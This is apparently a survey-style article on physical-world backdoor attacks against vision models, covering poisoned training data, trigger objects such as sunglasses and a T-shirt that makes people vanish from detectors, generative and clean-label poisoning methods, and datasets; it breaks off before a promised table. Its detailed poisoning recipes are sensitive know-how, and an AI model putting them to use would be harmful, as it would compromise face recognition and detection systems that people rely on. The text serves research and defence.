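# Physical-world backdoor triggers in vision systems

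## What a backdoor is and what changes when the trigger is a real object

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model works as its owner expects. In computer vision, the trigger can be digital, meaning a pattern that software writes into the pixels of an image file, or physical, meaning something in the world that a camera captures, such as a sticker, a pair of glasses, a T-shirt or a spot of laser light.

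NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes backdoors as a form of poisoning, its term for attacks on the training stage. Some other poisoning attacks lower a model's overall performance, so the owner can usually detect them through ordinary performance measurements. A backdoor leaves those measurements largely unchanged.

### A small example

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted a backdoor in a network that reads handwritten digits. Their training images came from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey-scale digit images, on which the untampered network reached 99.5% accuracy. Their trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which they had checked was dark in the genuine images. They copied a random share of the training images, lit the pixel in each copy and gave the copies a wrong label. For example, a 1 with the bright pixel might be labelled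 5, where 5 is the target class, the wrong answer that the attacker wants. They then trained the network on the genuine images and the doctored copies together.

They repeated this for all 90 pairings of a true digit with a target digit. The networks failed to output the target digit for at most 0.09% of triggered images. On ordinary images, their error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without the backdoor, and sometimes slightly lower. The normal check, testing the network on images held back from training, does not reveal the backdoor because none of those images has the trigger pixel lit.

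One could get the same behaviour from two networks side by side, one reading digits and one looking for the pixel, with a switch between them. The attacker cannot add a network, since the user fixes the architecture, but a single network turns out to have room for both jobs. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, write the training objective as a sum of two parts:

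$$\min_{\theta}\ \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta, x_i, y_i)}_{\text{clean loss}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell(\theta, x'_j, y_t)}_{\text{attack loss}}$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. There are $n$ clean images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, and $m$ poisoned images $x'_j$, all with the target label $y_t$. The training procedure does not distinguish between the sum over clean images and the sum over poisoned ones. The two sums conflict only where the model cannot easily tell a poisoned image from a clean one. If the trigger is distinctive and absent from the clean images, one set of weights can make both sums small.

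The poisoning rate is $m/(n+m)$, the share of the training data that the attacker has altered or supplied. It varies widely between experiments. In the digit experiment 10% was enough, while Wenger and colleagues needed 15 to 25% of a small set of face photographs. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, added about 50 images to a face dataset of roughly 600,000, which is less than 0.01%. The survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, divides by the size of the original dataset instead, so a rate of 25% becomes 33%.

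Two more numbers describe the result. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test images that the model gets right. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended. Abbasi and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr_{x}\big[f_\theta(T(x;\tau)) = y_t\big],$$

where $f_\theta$ is the model and $T$ is the operation that puts trigger $\tau$ into image $x$. For the bright pixel, $T$ is a line of code that anyone can run on the whole test set. For a pair of glasses there is no such line of code, and somebody has to go and take photographs. The version of the definition in Chen and colleagues suits that case better: the attacker has a key (the glasses), the key gives rise to a set of possible images, and the ASR is the probability that a member of this set gets the target label. A physical ASR is therefore always relative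 to the photographs that the experimenters happened to take. It also has a floor above zero. With ten people in the dataset, the models that Wenger and colleagues trained without any backdoor still scored about 10%.

The digit attack is dirty-label poisoning, because anyone who opened the file would see a 1 labelled as a 5. In clean-label poisoning, the labels look correct. NIST considers this the more realistic assumption, though clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned images.

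### From pixels to objects

The bright pixel exists only in the image file, so to set off the backdoor, the attacker must change the picture after the camera takes it and before the model receives it. Wenger and colleagues call this a strong assumption because it requires access to the image-processing pipeline while the system is running. An attacker who can already alter the camera feed of a car or a door lock may not need a backdoor. *CIS-BA* (2025), which presents an attack on object detectors, also counts the need for image editing as a weakness.

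When the trigger is a physical object such as a pair of glasses, the attacker only has to wear it in front of the camera. The earliest experiments already tried physical triggers. Gu and colleagues used a Post-it note on a stop sign, and Chen and colleagues used reading glasses.

An attacker who uses a real object as the trigger loses the exact control over pixels that software provides. Software can put the same values in the same place every time, in training and in use, but a real object has to be captured by a camera. *Narcissus* (2022), a study of clean-label attacks, describes two difficulties: the sensor loses information about the trigger, and the angle, rotation and background change from one picture to the next.

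In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021), Li, Zhai and colleagues tested how small changes to a trigger affect the attack success rate (ASR). They used CIFAR-10, a set of colour images only 32 pixels wide, and a trigger of three by three black and grey pixels in one corner. When they moved the trigger by two or three pixels at test time, the ASR fell from 100% to below 50%. Darkening its grey pixels also cut the ASR sharply, while brightening them made little difference. They then printed some triggered images and photographed the prints from near and far. The standard backdoor failed. A second model, trained on poisoned images that had been randomly flipped, shrunk and shifted, gave the target label for every photograph shown in the paper. The paper shows only a handful of prints and gives no success rate for them, so this is weak evidence of how often such a trigger would work.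 But it does suggest that for a backdoor to tolerate variation in the trigger, the poisoned training images have to include that variation.

Many experiments create that variation with little effort by using a pasted trigger, a picture of the object that software inserts into training images. The real object then appears only at test time.

A real object can also set off the backdoor by accident. Gu and colleagues could make sure that their pixel never lit up unintentionally, but an attacker who uses a blue T-shirt as the trigger can't prevent a stranger from wearing the same shirt or a similar one. These false activations matter to the attacker because they can reveal the backdoor. A good physical trigger therefore has to be ordinary enough to attract no attention and rare enough not to appear by chance.

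### Why a trigger is not an adversarial patch

Stickers that fool vision models are also familiar from a different attack. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, took image classifiers that other people had trained honestly and searched for a printable pattern $p$ that would make them answer "toaster":

$$\hat p = \arg\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat y \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

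Here $A$ places the patch on image $x$ at location $l$ after a transformation $t$, such as a rotation or a change of scale, and $\hat y$ is the class the attacker wants. Averaging over many images, locations and transformations makes the patch work in scenes the attacker has never seen. In the demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table as a banana with 97% confidence. With the printed patch beside the banana, it labelled the photograph as a toaster with 99% confidence.

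This formula optimizes the pixels of the patch for fixed weights, while the backdoor loss above optimizes the weights for a fixed trigger. Most of the practical differences follow from this. The look of a patch depends on the model it has to fool, and is often a garish swirl. A backdoor trigger can be nearly any object the attacker likes, although Wenger and colleagues had poor results with earrings. However, the maker of a patch needs no access to the training, only to the finished model or to similar ones. Similar models are less effective for this. When Brown and colleagues tried their patch on a phone app that they had not used to optimize it, the patch worked only if it filled a large part of the picture.

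Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, judge that triggers usually succeed far more often than patches, especially when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, add that movement, angle, distance and creases in the fabric all degrade patches. However, both papers compare separate studies that used different models, and the experiment with the shifted square shows that a carelessly trained trigger is also fragile. The backdoor attacker's advantage is the opportunity to train robustness into the model, whereas the maker of a patch has to find it in an existing model.

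Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples (inputs crafted to fool a model that has not been tampered with, such as adversarial patches) were fixed. They reasoned that neural networks are meant to recognise a property of an input and treat inputs with that property specially.

### How the attacker gets in

A backdoor requires access to the data or the training before the model is finished. Ma and colleagues consider three ways to get it.

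A data-only attacker can contribute training data but never touches the training run. Developers gather images from the internet and pay outside firms to collect and label more, so a supplier or an employee can add poisoned ones. In the version of this attack that Chen and colleagues study, the attacker does not know the model or see any of the other training images. Checking the data takes a lot of work, especially for object detection, where one image can hold dozens of labelled objects and a deliberately wrong label can look like a mistake.

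A training-control attacker is one who trains the model. For example, a customer without the hardware or skill to train a network might send a contractor a dataset and a description of the network, and get back the weights. In the scenario of Gu and colleagues, the customer accepts the model if it reaches an agreed accuracy on images that the contractor has never had. As long as the model meets that requirement, the contractor can do anything, including adding poisoned images, changing the learning rate, rewriting the loss or setting weights by hand.

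An attacker can also publish a pretrained model for others to adapt to their own tasks. The attacker may not control the adaptation, so the backdoor has to survive some retraining on clean data. Gu and colleagues tested this by training a backdoored network on US traffic signs, then retraining its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The adapted network classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. A network without the backdoor, adapted in the same way, classified 70.2% of the triggered signs correctly. The backdoor therefore survived, but was much weaker. Ma and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, who can also manipulate the adaptation data.

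### Object detectors

The digit reader gives one answer per image. A car or a surveillance camera needs an object detector, which draws a box around each object and attaches a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Researchers check a box's position by comparing it with a box drawn by a person. They use intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two squares ten pixels wide are offset sideways by three pixels, their IoU is 70/130, or 0.54, which passes the usual threshold of 0.5. If they are offset by five pixels, the IoU is 50/150, or 0.33, and the detector's box counts as a miss.

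Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that might contain an object and then classify them. One-stage detectors such as the YOLO family predict boxes and classes in a single pass, which is faster. Newer detectors built on the transformer architecture predict the whole set of objects at once. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), who work for the company that develops this version, describe YOLO as the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry. Backdoor experiments on detectors mostly use YOLOv3, YOLOv4, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which are several generations older.

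A detector often produces several boxes for one object. Non-maximum suppression then keeps the most confident box and deletes the others that overlap it heavily, usually comparing only boxes of the same class. Most convolutional detectors still rely on it, but YOLO26 and the transformer designs can work without it.

For object detectors, the counterpart of clean accuracy is mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of reported boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Accepting less confident boxes raises recall and tends to lower precision. The area under the precision-recall curve is the average precision for one class, and mAP is the mean over all classes. As with the digits, a backdoor can leave mAP almost unchanged. One YOLOv3 model in a study by Ma and colleagues scored 86.19 without a backdoor and 86.14 with one. They count a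 box as correct at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Other studies average over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which gives lower numbers, so mAP figures from different studies are often not comparable.

A detector's many outputs also give the attacker more to choose from than a classifier does. Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *BadDet*, worked out the main options, and each comes down to a different edit of the training labels:

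- In a generation attack, they put the trigger at a random spot and add a box of the target class around it. The model learns to report an object that is not there.
- In a misclassification attack, they put the trigger on an object, leave its box alone and change its class. In a "global" variant, one trigger in the corner of the image changes the class of every object in it.
- In a disappearance attack, also called cloaking, they put the trigger on an object and delete its box.

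*ODPure* (2026), a paper on defences, still uses these categories. A single backdoor can also produce all three effects across a whole scene, as in Detector Collapse, an attack cited in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026).

ASR needs more careful interpretation for a detector than for a classifier. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) counts a misclassification as a success if the detector reports the triggered object under the target class, and a disappearance as a success if it no longer reports the object under its true class, both at an IoU of 0.5. But a detector can meet the misclassification criterion and still report the correct class, because it can draw two boxes on the same object, one with each label. The paper therefore adds the true detection rate (TDR), the share of triggered objects that the detector still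 reports under their correct class. For the BadDet misclassification attack on FCOS, a one-stage detector, it reports an ASR of 99.45% and a TDR of 75.94%, which means the attack almost always added the wrong label but failed to remove the right one about three times in four. The same problem may go unnoticed in older studies that report only ASR.

Ma and colleagues define attack success rate (ASR) as the share of video frames in which the person wearing the trigger T-shirt escapes detection. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so their 11,400 frames from 17 short clips provide much less evidence than 11,400 independent images would.

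Researchers disagree somewhat about whether poisoned data alone can plant a reliable backdoor in a detector. Ma and colleagues did it in three one-stage detectors with about 550 photographs, some 3% of the training data. The same approach did not work well on Faster R-CNN until they also changed the loss, which only an attacker who controls training can do. When Dunnett and colleagues poisoned every image they could, FCOS and Faster R-CNN still drew some correct boxes next to the wrong ones. They found data-only disappearance attacks unreliable on one-stage detectors too. Their own attack adds a penalty during training whenever the model confidently gives a triggered object its true class. The triggers probably explain part of the difference in results. Ma and colleagues photographed a shirt that covers a person's torso, and wanted only people to vanish. Dunnett and colleagues pasted in a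 small blue square, about a tenth as wide as the object's shorter side, and wanted it to work on objects of every class.

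## How poisoned training images with physical triggers are made

To plant a backdoor triggered by a blue T-shirt, an attacker needs training images that contain the shirt. The attacker can photograph people wearing it, paste a cut-out of it into existing pictures, add it with a generative model, or search public datasets for pictures that already contain a suitable object. The choice affects how much effort the attack takes and how well the backdoor responds to the physical object.

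### Photographing the trigger

Wenger and colleagues photographed ten volunteers without a trigger and with each of seven triggers: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. Using one phone, indoors and outdoors, they took 535 clean photographs and 2,670 with a trigger, or about 38 of each person with each trigger. They used this set for both training and testing. At a poisoning rate of 25%, they trained on roughly 143 photographs of a given trigger and 428 clean ones, which left about 240 photographs of that trigger for measuring the attack.

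This method assumes that the attacker can get pictures of the people in the dataset wearing the trigger. That is easy with volunteers but hard with, say, the staff of a company whose door lock the attacker wants to fool. Wenger and colleagues also tested a weaker attack, in which the attacker supplies photographs of only 10 of the 75 people in the dataset, and most of their triggers still worked.

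Photographs can also contain clues that the experimenter did not intend. In a side experiment with everyday objects, Wenger and colleagues put a yellow smiley sticker on backpacks, mugs, laptops and other things around them, and took 40 pictures for each of nine classes. The clean pictures came from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Clean accuracy and ASR both levelled off at around 90%. But only the triggered pictures were taken in the researchers' own surroundings, so the model could have learned to recognise the setting as well as the sticker. The face photographs are less open to this objection, because the same volunteers posed with and without the triggers.

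Ma and colleagues dealt with the problem more directly in their dataset for object detectors. Three volunteers wore the trigger, a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear, as well as black and yellow shirts with the same bear. The team filmed them indoors and outdoors and cut the videos into frames. One student drew a box around every person except the one in blue, and a second student checked the boxes. People in the other shirts kept their boxes, so neither the bear nor the setting was enough to predict a missing box. This produced 502 images, and the team added 50 more taken in difficult conditions such as poor light and long distance. The shirts cost about $3.50 each, so most of the expense was labour.

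*CIS-BA* criticises this approach for trying to make the backdoor robust by covering real-world conditions one after another. The paper proposes a rival method, but its criticism is reasonable because an attacker has no pictures of conditions they did not foresee.

*Synthesizing Physical Backdoor Datasets* (Yang, La and colleagues, 2023) uses ImageNet to illustrate the effort involved. The dataset has about 1.3 million images, so poisoning 5% of them would require 65,000 photographs with the trigger. This is close to a worst case. Ma and colleagues needed 552 images, and Chen and colleagues only about 50.

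### Pasting a picture of the trigger

Pasting requires little more than one good picture of the object. Wenger and colleagues photographed sunglasses and a bandana against a blank background, cut them out with software, and laid the cut-outs over clean photographs of faces. They trained models on these composites at poisoning rates from 0 to 40%, then tested them on more composites and on photographs of people wearing the real objects. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of these test images that the model assigned to the target person, averaged over five choices of target. The ASR was high for both kinds of image, and the curve for the real objects closely followed the curve for the pasted ones. An attacker could therefore poison a face dataset without photographing anyone wearing the trigger.

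However, sunglasses and bandanas are favourable cases because both are large and sit in a predictable place on the face. Most of the photographs were also well-lit and taken from the front, so a flat cut-out covers roughly the same pixels as the real object would. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) cites some support from another task, an attack on lane detection in which digitally altered training images planted a backdoor that real traffic cones activated.

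Pasted triggers have worked less well on road signs. According to Dunnett and colleagues, *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors in the Physical World* (Doan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found that these triggers transferred poorly to real signs and that mixing in images of real triggers improved the attack.

A detector has to find signs at many distances. A sticker on a distant sign covers only a few pixels, while a cut-out pasted at a fixed size always covers the same number. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) therefore scales the trigger to the size of the object it is pasted on, since the two shrink together as the camera moves away. The method also adds simulated physical disturbances during training, choosing the ones that make the trigger hardest for the detector to pick up. Only an attacker who controls training can use this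 step.

*DETOUR* (2026) uses a mug as the trigger. It inserts pictures of the mug from several viewpoints at many positions and sizes, so that the backdoor does not depend on where the mug stands or which side faces the camera. This takes much less work than photographing the mug in every scene, but it shows that one cut-out is not always enough.

Printing a trigger designed on a computer introduces further differences. *BadCLIP++* (2026), an attack on models that learn from images paired with text, tested printed stickers on models trained only with the digital version. The printed copies had uneven colour saturation, blurred edges and small errors in size. A trigger cut out of a photo of an existing object avoids this problem, but it keeps the lighting of the original photo.

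### Adding the trigger with a generative model

A generative image model can draw the trigger object into the scene with its own shadows and perspective. Yang and colleagues built an automated procedure around such models. It chooses a trigger, makes the images and discards bad results.

To choose a trigger, the researchers showed the training images to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, and asked which five objects would be suitable to add. They then calculated how often it suggested each object for each of their five ImageNet classes (dogs, cats, bags, bottles and chairs). They advise against objects suggested for more than half of the images, because these would set off the backdoor too often by chance, and objects suggested for fewer than 10%, because these would look out of place. "Book" fell between the two limits for all five classes. They chose a second trigger,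 a tennis ball, themselves.

The percentages are an imperfect guide to accidental triggering because they measure how often a model rates an object as fitting, while false activations depend on how often the object is present.

Yang and colleagues made the images in two ways, both with diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise from it step by step:

- **Editing.** They gave existing photographs to InstructDiffusion with an instruction such as "Add tennis ball into the image". This leaves most of the original picture unchanged.
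- **Generation.** They had Stable Diffusion create whole pictures from a text description of the subject, the trigger and the background. This suits an attacker who has only a list of class names and wants to publish a new dataset as bait.

Both methods sometimes left out the trigger or the main subject, or produced unnatural details. To filter the results, Yang and colleagues used ImageReward, a model that predicts how well people would rate an image for a given description. They scored each image against the text "A photo of a dog with a tennis ball", changing the class and trigger as needed, and kept the highest-scoring images.

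They then trained a standard classifier, ResNet-18, with "dog" as the target class. To test it, they used seven phones and a compact camera to photograph real dogs, cats, bags, bottles and chairs, with and without a real tennis ball or book beside them.

| Training images | Trigger | Poisoning rates tried | Clean accuracy, real photographs | ASR, real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | Tennis ball | 5 and 10% | 79–82% | 81–82% |
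| Edited | Book | 5 and 10% | 79% | 66–71% |
| Generated | Tennis ball | 10 to 50% | 56–61% | 86–95% |
| Generated | Book | 10 to 50% | 59–64% | 58–84% |

Tennis balls worked better as triggers than books, probably because tennis balls look much alike, while books differ in colour and thickness. The generated images usually gave a higher attack success rate than the edited ones. Yang and colleagues attribute this to trigger size, because Stable Diffusion tended to put a large trigger in the foreground, whereas the editor added a small ball or left the book in the background.

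Models trained on the generated datasets scored above 99% on the ordinary test images but only 56 to 64% on real photographs. This is a drawback for an attacker, because a buyer who tried such a model with a camera would soon notice that it worked badly, even without suspecting a backdoor. Models trained on edited images had a smaller drop, from about 94% to about 80%. The paper gives no figure for an untampered model on the same photographs, so it is unclear whether the backdoor contributed to the drop.

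The success rates are probably somewhat too high as well. Yang and colleagues define the real ASR as accuracy on the photographs with a trigger, but 164 of the 606 tennis ball photographs show dogs, which the model should label as dogs even without a backdoor. The published percentages fit a total of about 600 photographs, so they seem to include the dogs. If the model got all the dogs right, an ASR of 80.5% corresponds to about 73% on the other four classes, which is still a working backdoor, made without staging any training images.

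Sun, Jiang and colleagues attack systems that recognise the same person across different cameras. They use a diffusion model to add bags, hats and other accessories to pictures of pedestrians.

### Finding triggers in existing datasets

Many public photographs already show two or more objects together, such as a guitarist in jeans. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues realised that they could turn such pictures into poisoned data by changing the labels, without altering the images. If pictures of guitars with jeans and pictures of horses with jeans are all labelled "umbrella", jeans become a trigger for "umbrella".

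The hard part is finding an object that appears often enough with enough other classes. The researchers searched ImageNet and Open Images, a collection of about 1.7 million pictures in which people have checked the labels of the objects. Open Images has an average of 9.8 labelled objects per picture. ImageNet normally has one label per picture, so they used additional labels that another model had produced. Their method works as follows:

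1. **Count the co-occurrences.** For every pair of classes $i$ and $j$, they count the pictures $M_{ij}$ that contain both.
2. **Build a graph.** Each class becomes a point. A line joins two points if $M_{ij}$ reaches a minimum, which they set at 15, and the count becomes the weight of the line.
3. **Rank the possible triggers.** A good trigger has lines to many classes, so they look for the points that are most central to the graph. They try four measures of centrality. The simplest, degree, counts a point's lines or adds up their weights. Betweenness, which gave the most consistent results, measures how often a point $v$ lies on the shortest routes between other points:
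$$B(v) = \sum_{a,b \,\neq\, v} \frac{n_{ab}(v)}{n_{ab}}.$$
For each pair of other points $a$ and $b$, $n_{ab}$ counts the shortest paths that join them, and $n_{ab}(v)$ counts how many of these go through $v$.
4. **Choose the classes to poison.** They take the classes joined to the trigger and look for the largest group in which no two are joined to each other, called a maximum independent set. Finding the exact answer can take far too long on a large graph, so they approximate it.
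5. **Discard unsuitable sets.** They require at least five classes, each with at least 200 pictures without the trigger and 50 with it. They also remove triggers such as "human hand" and "man", which would appear by accident too often.

Step 4 prevents the model from learning the wrong association. Suppose guitars and motorcycles often appeared together, and many of these pictures also contained jeans. After relabelling, the model might associate motorcycles with the label "umbrella". When the chosen classes rarely appear together, jeans are the main thing the poisoned pictures have in common.

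The search found many candidate triggers. In Open Images they included jeans, wheels, chairs, glasses, dresses and houseplants. In ImageNet they included jeans, doormats, buckets, plastic bags, wigs and chain-link fences. Doormats, for example, could be used to poison a set of classes made up of loafers, guinea pigs and several dog breeds.

To test the results, the researchers retrained the last layers of a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet, using sets of about ten classes and a poisoning rate of 20%. They averaged their measurements over the three most central triggers and over different target classes. They call the attack success rate "trigger accuracy".

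| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Images | No backdoor | 79% | 0% |
| Open Images | Backdoor, without step 4 | 58% | 63% |
| Open Images | Backdoor, full method | 72% | 68% |
| ImageNet | No backdoor | 81% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Backdoor, without step 4 | 59% | 71% |
| ImageNet | Backdoor, full method | 70% | 58% |

Step 4 clearly improves clean accuracy, but on ImageNet it also lowers the attack success rate. The best result was for jeans in Open Images, with 77% clean accuracy and a 75% attack success rate.

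Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe these models as behaving like those trained on staged photographs. The trigger does work, and the backdoor defences they tried mostly failed, but the backdoors are much weaker. In the earlier face experiments, six of the seven triggers reached an attack success rate of at least 98% on one network, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The models here lose 7 to 11 percentage points of clean accuracy, so a customer who knew what accuracy to expect might well reject them.

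Part of the reason may be that "jeans" covers many different garments, some of them barely visible. The method depends on examples of an object looking fairly similar and on the labels being right. The test pictures come from the same public datasets as the training pictures, so the experiments do not show how well a particular pair of jeans would work as a trigger in front of a new camera.

Common triggers like jeans and chairs would also constantly activate an attacker's backdoor by accident, so the method is more useful for research than for attacks. It gives researchers real photographs of real objects at almost no cost, and the code is public.

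### What datasets exist

The table lists collections that contain real triggers. Synthetic training images are not included.

| Collection | Trigger | Task | Size | Capture conditions | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenger and colleagues, faces | Seven accessories and marks | Face recognition, 10 people | 535 clean and 2,670 triggered photographs | Indoors and outdoors, one phone | Closed |
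| Wenger and colleagues, objects | Yellow smiley sticker | Classification, 9 classes | 360 triggered photographs, 1,080 clean ones from ImageNet | The authors' surroundings | No release announced |
| Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Jeans, chairs, doormats and others | Classification, mostly about 10 classes per trigger | At least 200 clean and 50 triggered photographs per class | Varied, existing public photographs | Code public |
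| Yang and colleagues, test set | Tennis ball, book | Classification, 5 classes | 332 clean photographs, 606 with a ball, 292 with a book | Seven phones and a compact camera | No release announced |
| Doan and colleagues | Triggers on road signs | Sign detection | Videos of several kinds of sign, including stop and give-way signs | Real signs | Public |
| Ma and colleagues | Blue T-shirt with a bear | Person detection | 552 training images, 19 videos with about 11,800 frames | One phone model for the videos; rooms, a corridor, a car park entrance, crowds | Public, faces obscured |

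Yang and colleagues print a total of 238 for the book photographs, but their figures for the five classes add up to 292.

The T-shirt collection, from 2025, is the most recent of these. *BadCLIP++* and *DETOUR* used new photographs in 2026, but of a narrower kind. *BadCLIP++* used two phones to photograph printed stickers on more than ten types of object, such as fruit, crockery and food packages, and *DETOUR* used photographs of its mug.

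Face data is scarce mainly because of privacy. Wenger and colleagues obtained approval from their university's ethics board and written consent from all ten volunteers. They kept the photographs on a secure server for their own use only. Other researchers therefore cannot rerun the experiments on the same faces and must recruit their own volunteers.

Ma and colleagues could publish their pictures because they had obscured the faces, which does little harm when the task is to detect people. In a face recognition dataset, obscuring the faces would remove the information the model needs. Filming in public raises questions of consent even when faces are obscured. Ma and colleagues report that all participants agreed to the use of their images, but in two of the crowd videos the people around the wearer did not know about the experiment.

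## Poisoning with correct labels

Most of the attacks described so far use wrong labels, which a person looking through the data can easily spot when the trigger is a visible object. Suppose an employee wants a face recognition system to mistake them for the company's CEO whenever they wear a certain pair of sunglasses. In a dirty-label attack, they add photographs of themselves in the sunglasses to the CEO's folder. A reviewer who opens the folder sees the wrong person. One such photograph could be a filing error, but thirty with the same sunglasses look deliberate, and the reviewer can easily find the rest by looking for the sunglasses.

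In a clean-label attack, every picture in the CEO's folder shows the CEO. The reviewer therefore finds no wrong labels, but the backdoor is much harder to plant.

### Why a plain photograph is a weak poison

The simplest clean-label attack would be to add photographs of the CEO wearing the sunglasses to the training data, so that the model learns to connect the two. This would probably teach the model little about the sunglasses, because it can already recognise the CEO by their face.

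The training loss shows why. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, $\ell = -\log p_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to the labelled class. The strength with which one image pushes up the model's raw score $z_t$ for that class is

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_t} = 1 - p_t.$$

If a photograph of the employee is labelled "CEO" and the model gives that label a 1% probability, the push is 0.99. If the photograph shows the CEO in sunglasses and the model gives the label a 99% probability, the push is 0.01, about a hundred times weaker. The real gap may be smaller, since sunglasses hide part of the face and make the CEO harder to recognise. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) gives the same explanation for text, that the contents of a correctly labelled example already fit its label.

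The photographs of the CEO also don't train the model to give the sunglasses more weight than the face, because both are evidence for the same label. The model must do this for the backdoor to work when the employee puts on the sunglasses, and dirty-label photographs train it on exactly this case.

Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, tested this simple attack with sunglasses. They chose five pairs of people, with one person in each pair to wear the trigger and the other as the target. They then added photographs of the target in sunglasses until these made up 5 or 10% of the target's pictures. The ASR, here the share of the wearer's sunglasses photographs that the model assigned to the target, was 0.0% for four of the pairs.

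For the fifth pair, the ASR was 35% at the lower rate and 81.5% at the higher one. But this model had confused the wearer with the target in 26% of the sunglasses photographs before the researchers added any to the training data. They suspect that the target's ordinary eyeglasses looked like the sunglasses, and the ASR fell drastically when they removed the training pictures that most resembled them. An attacker who can try many pairs of people could look for such a coincidence and strengthen it.

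### Hiding the trigger in a perturbation

A clean-label attack therefore has to make the trigger useful for predicting the label. As Dao and colleagues recount, Turner, Tsipras and Madry introduced clean-label backdoors by obscuring the natural features of target-class pictures before adding the trigger, so that the trigger is the easiest thing to learn. *Narcissus* instead optimizes a trigger pattern that strongly indicates the target class. The attacker needs only pictures of that class and control of 0.05% of the training data. However, the printed pattern is conspicuous, so an attacker who wants an ordinary pair of sunglasses as the trigger can't use this method.

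Dao and colleagues keep the ordinary object but leave it out of the training images altogether. They take correctly labelled pictures of the target and add a faint perturbation $\delta$, calculated so that a model trained on them will respond to the real object. Their attacker can alter some of the target's pictures and knows the architecture of the victim's model, but does not control its training. The attacker also has photographs of the source, the person who will wear the trigger, with the trigger on. This is a reasonable assumption, since the source is probably the attacker or an accomplice. The objective is

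$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty<\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x_s}\big[\ell(\theta(\delta),\tilde x_s,y_t)\big] \quad\text{where}\quad \theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_\theta\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}\ell(\theta,x,y).$$

Here $\tilde x_s$ is a photograph of the source with the trigger, $y_t$ is the target class and $D_p$ is the training set, including the perturbed pictures. The right-hand part represents the victim training a model on this data as usual, and the left-hand part represents the attacker's goal of making that model classify the source as the target. The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the perturbation faint. At 16/255, the higher of the two values in the paper's main comparison, each colour value can change by at most about 6% of its range.

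Solving this exactly would mean retraining the model after every small change to $\delta$, so Dao and colleagues tried three shortcuts. Gradient matching worked best. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which a training example moves the model's weights. The attacker adjusts $\delta$ to minimize

$$1-\frac{\nabla_\theta L_{\text{poi}}\cdot\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}}{\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{poi}}\|\,\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}\|},$$

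where $L_{\text{poi}}$ is the loss on the perturbed, correctly labelled pictures of the target, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss on trigger photographs of the source with the target's label. The expression is zero when the two gradients point the same way. In the example of the CEO, a correctly labelled picture of the CEO then changes the model in much the same direction as a mislabelled picture of the employee in sunglasses would.

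The researchers took 3,344 photographs of ten volunteers without a trigger and 9,790 with one of seven facial accessories. They also combined a public dataset of pictures of 45 kinds of mammal with their own photographs of cats, about 1,500 of which included a tennis ball, a phone or a book.

With $\epsilon$ at 16/255 and 10% of the target's pictures perturbed, gradient matching with sunglasses as the trigger reached ASRs of 98 to 100% for all five pairs of people. With $\epsilon$ at 8/255, the ASR ranged from 0% to 98% depending on the pair. The attack was much weaker on animals. When a tennis ball was meant to make the model classify a cat as a fox, kangaroo, mongoose, sea lion or tapir, the ASR was 10 to 36% with $\epsilon$ at 16/255. Dao and colleagues think this is because sunglasses cover the eyes and nose, which a face recognition model relies on, while a tennis ball leaves the cat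 in full view.

The conference version of the paper, *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, 2026), improves the method and compares it with dirty-label poisoning. The attacker now crafts the perturbation on three models at once and retrains them during the process. Each attack in the table below uses 26 to 30 poisoned images, less than 0.3% of the training data, and the victim retrains all layers of a pretrained network. The table gives ASRs in per cent, measured on photographs of the real object.

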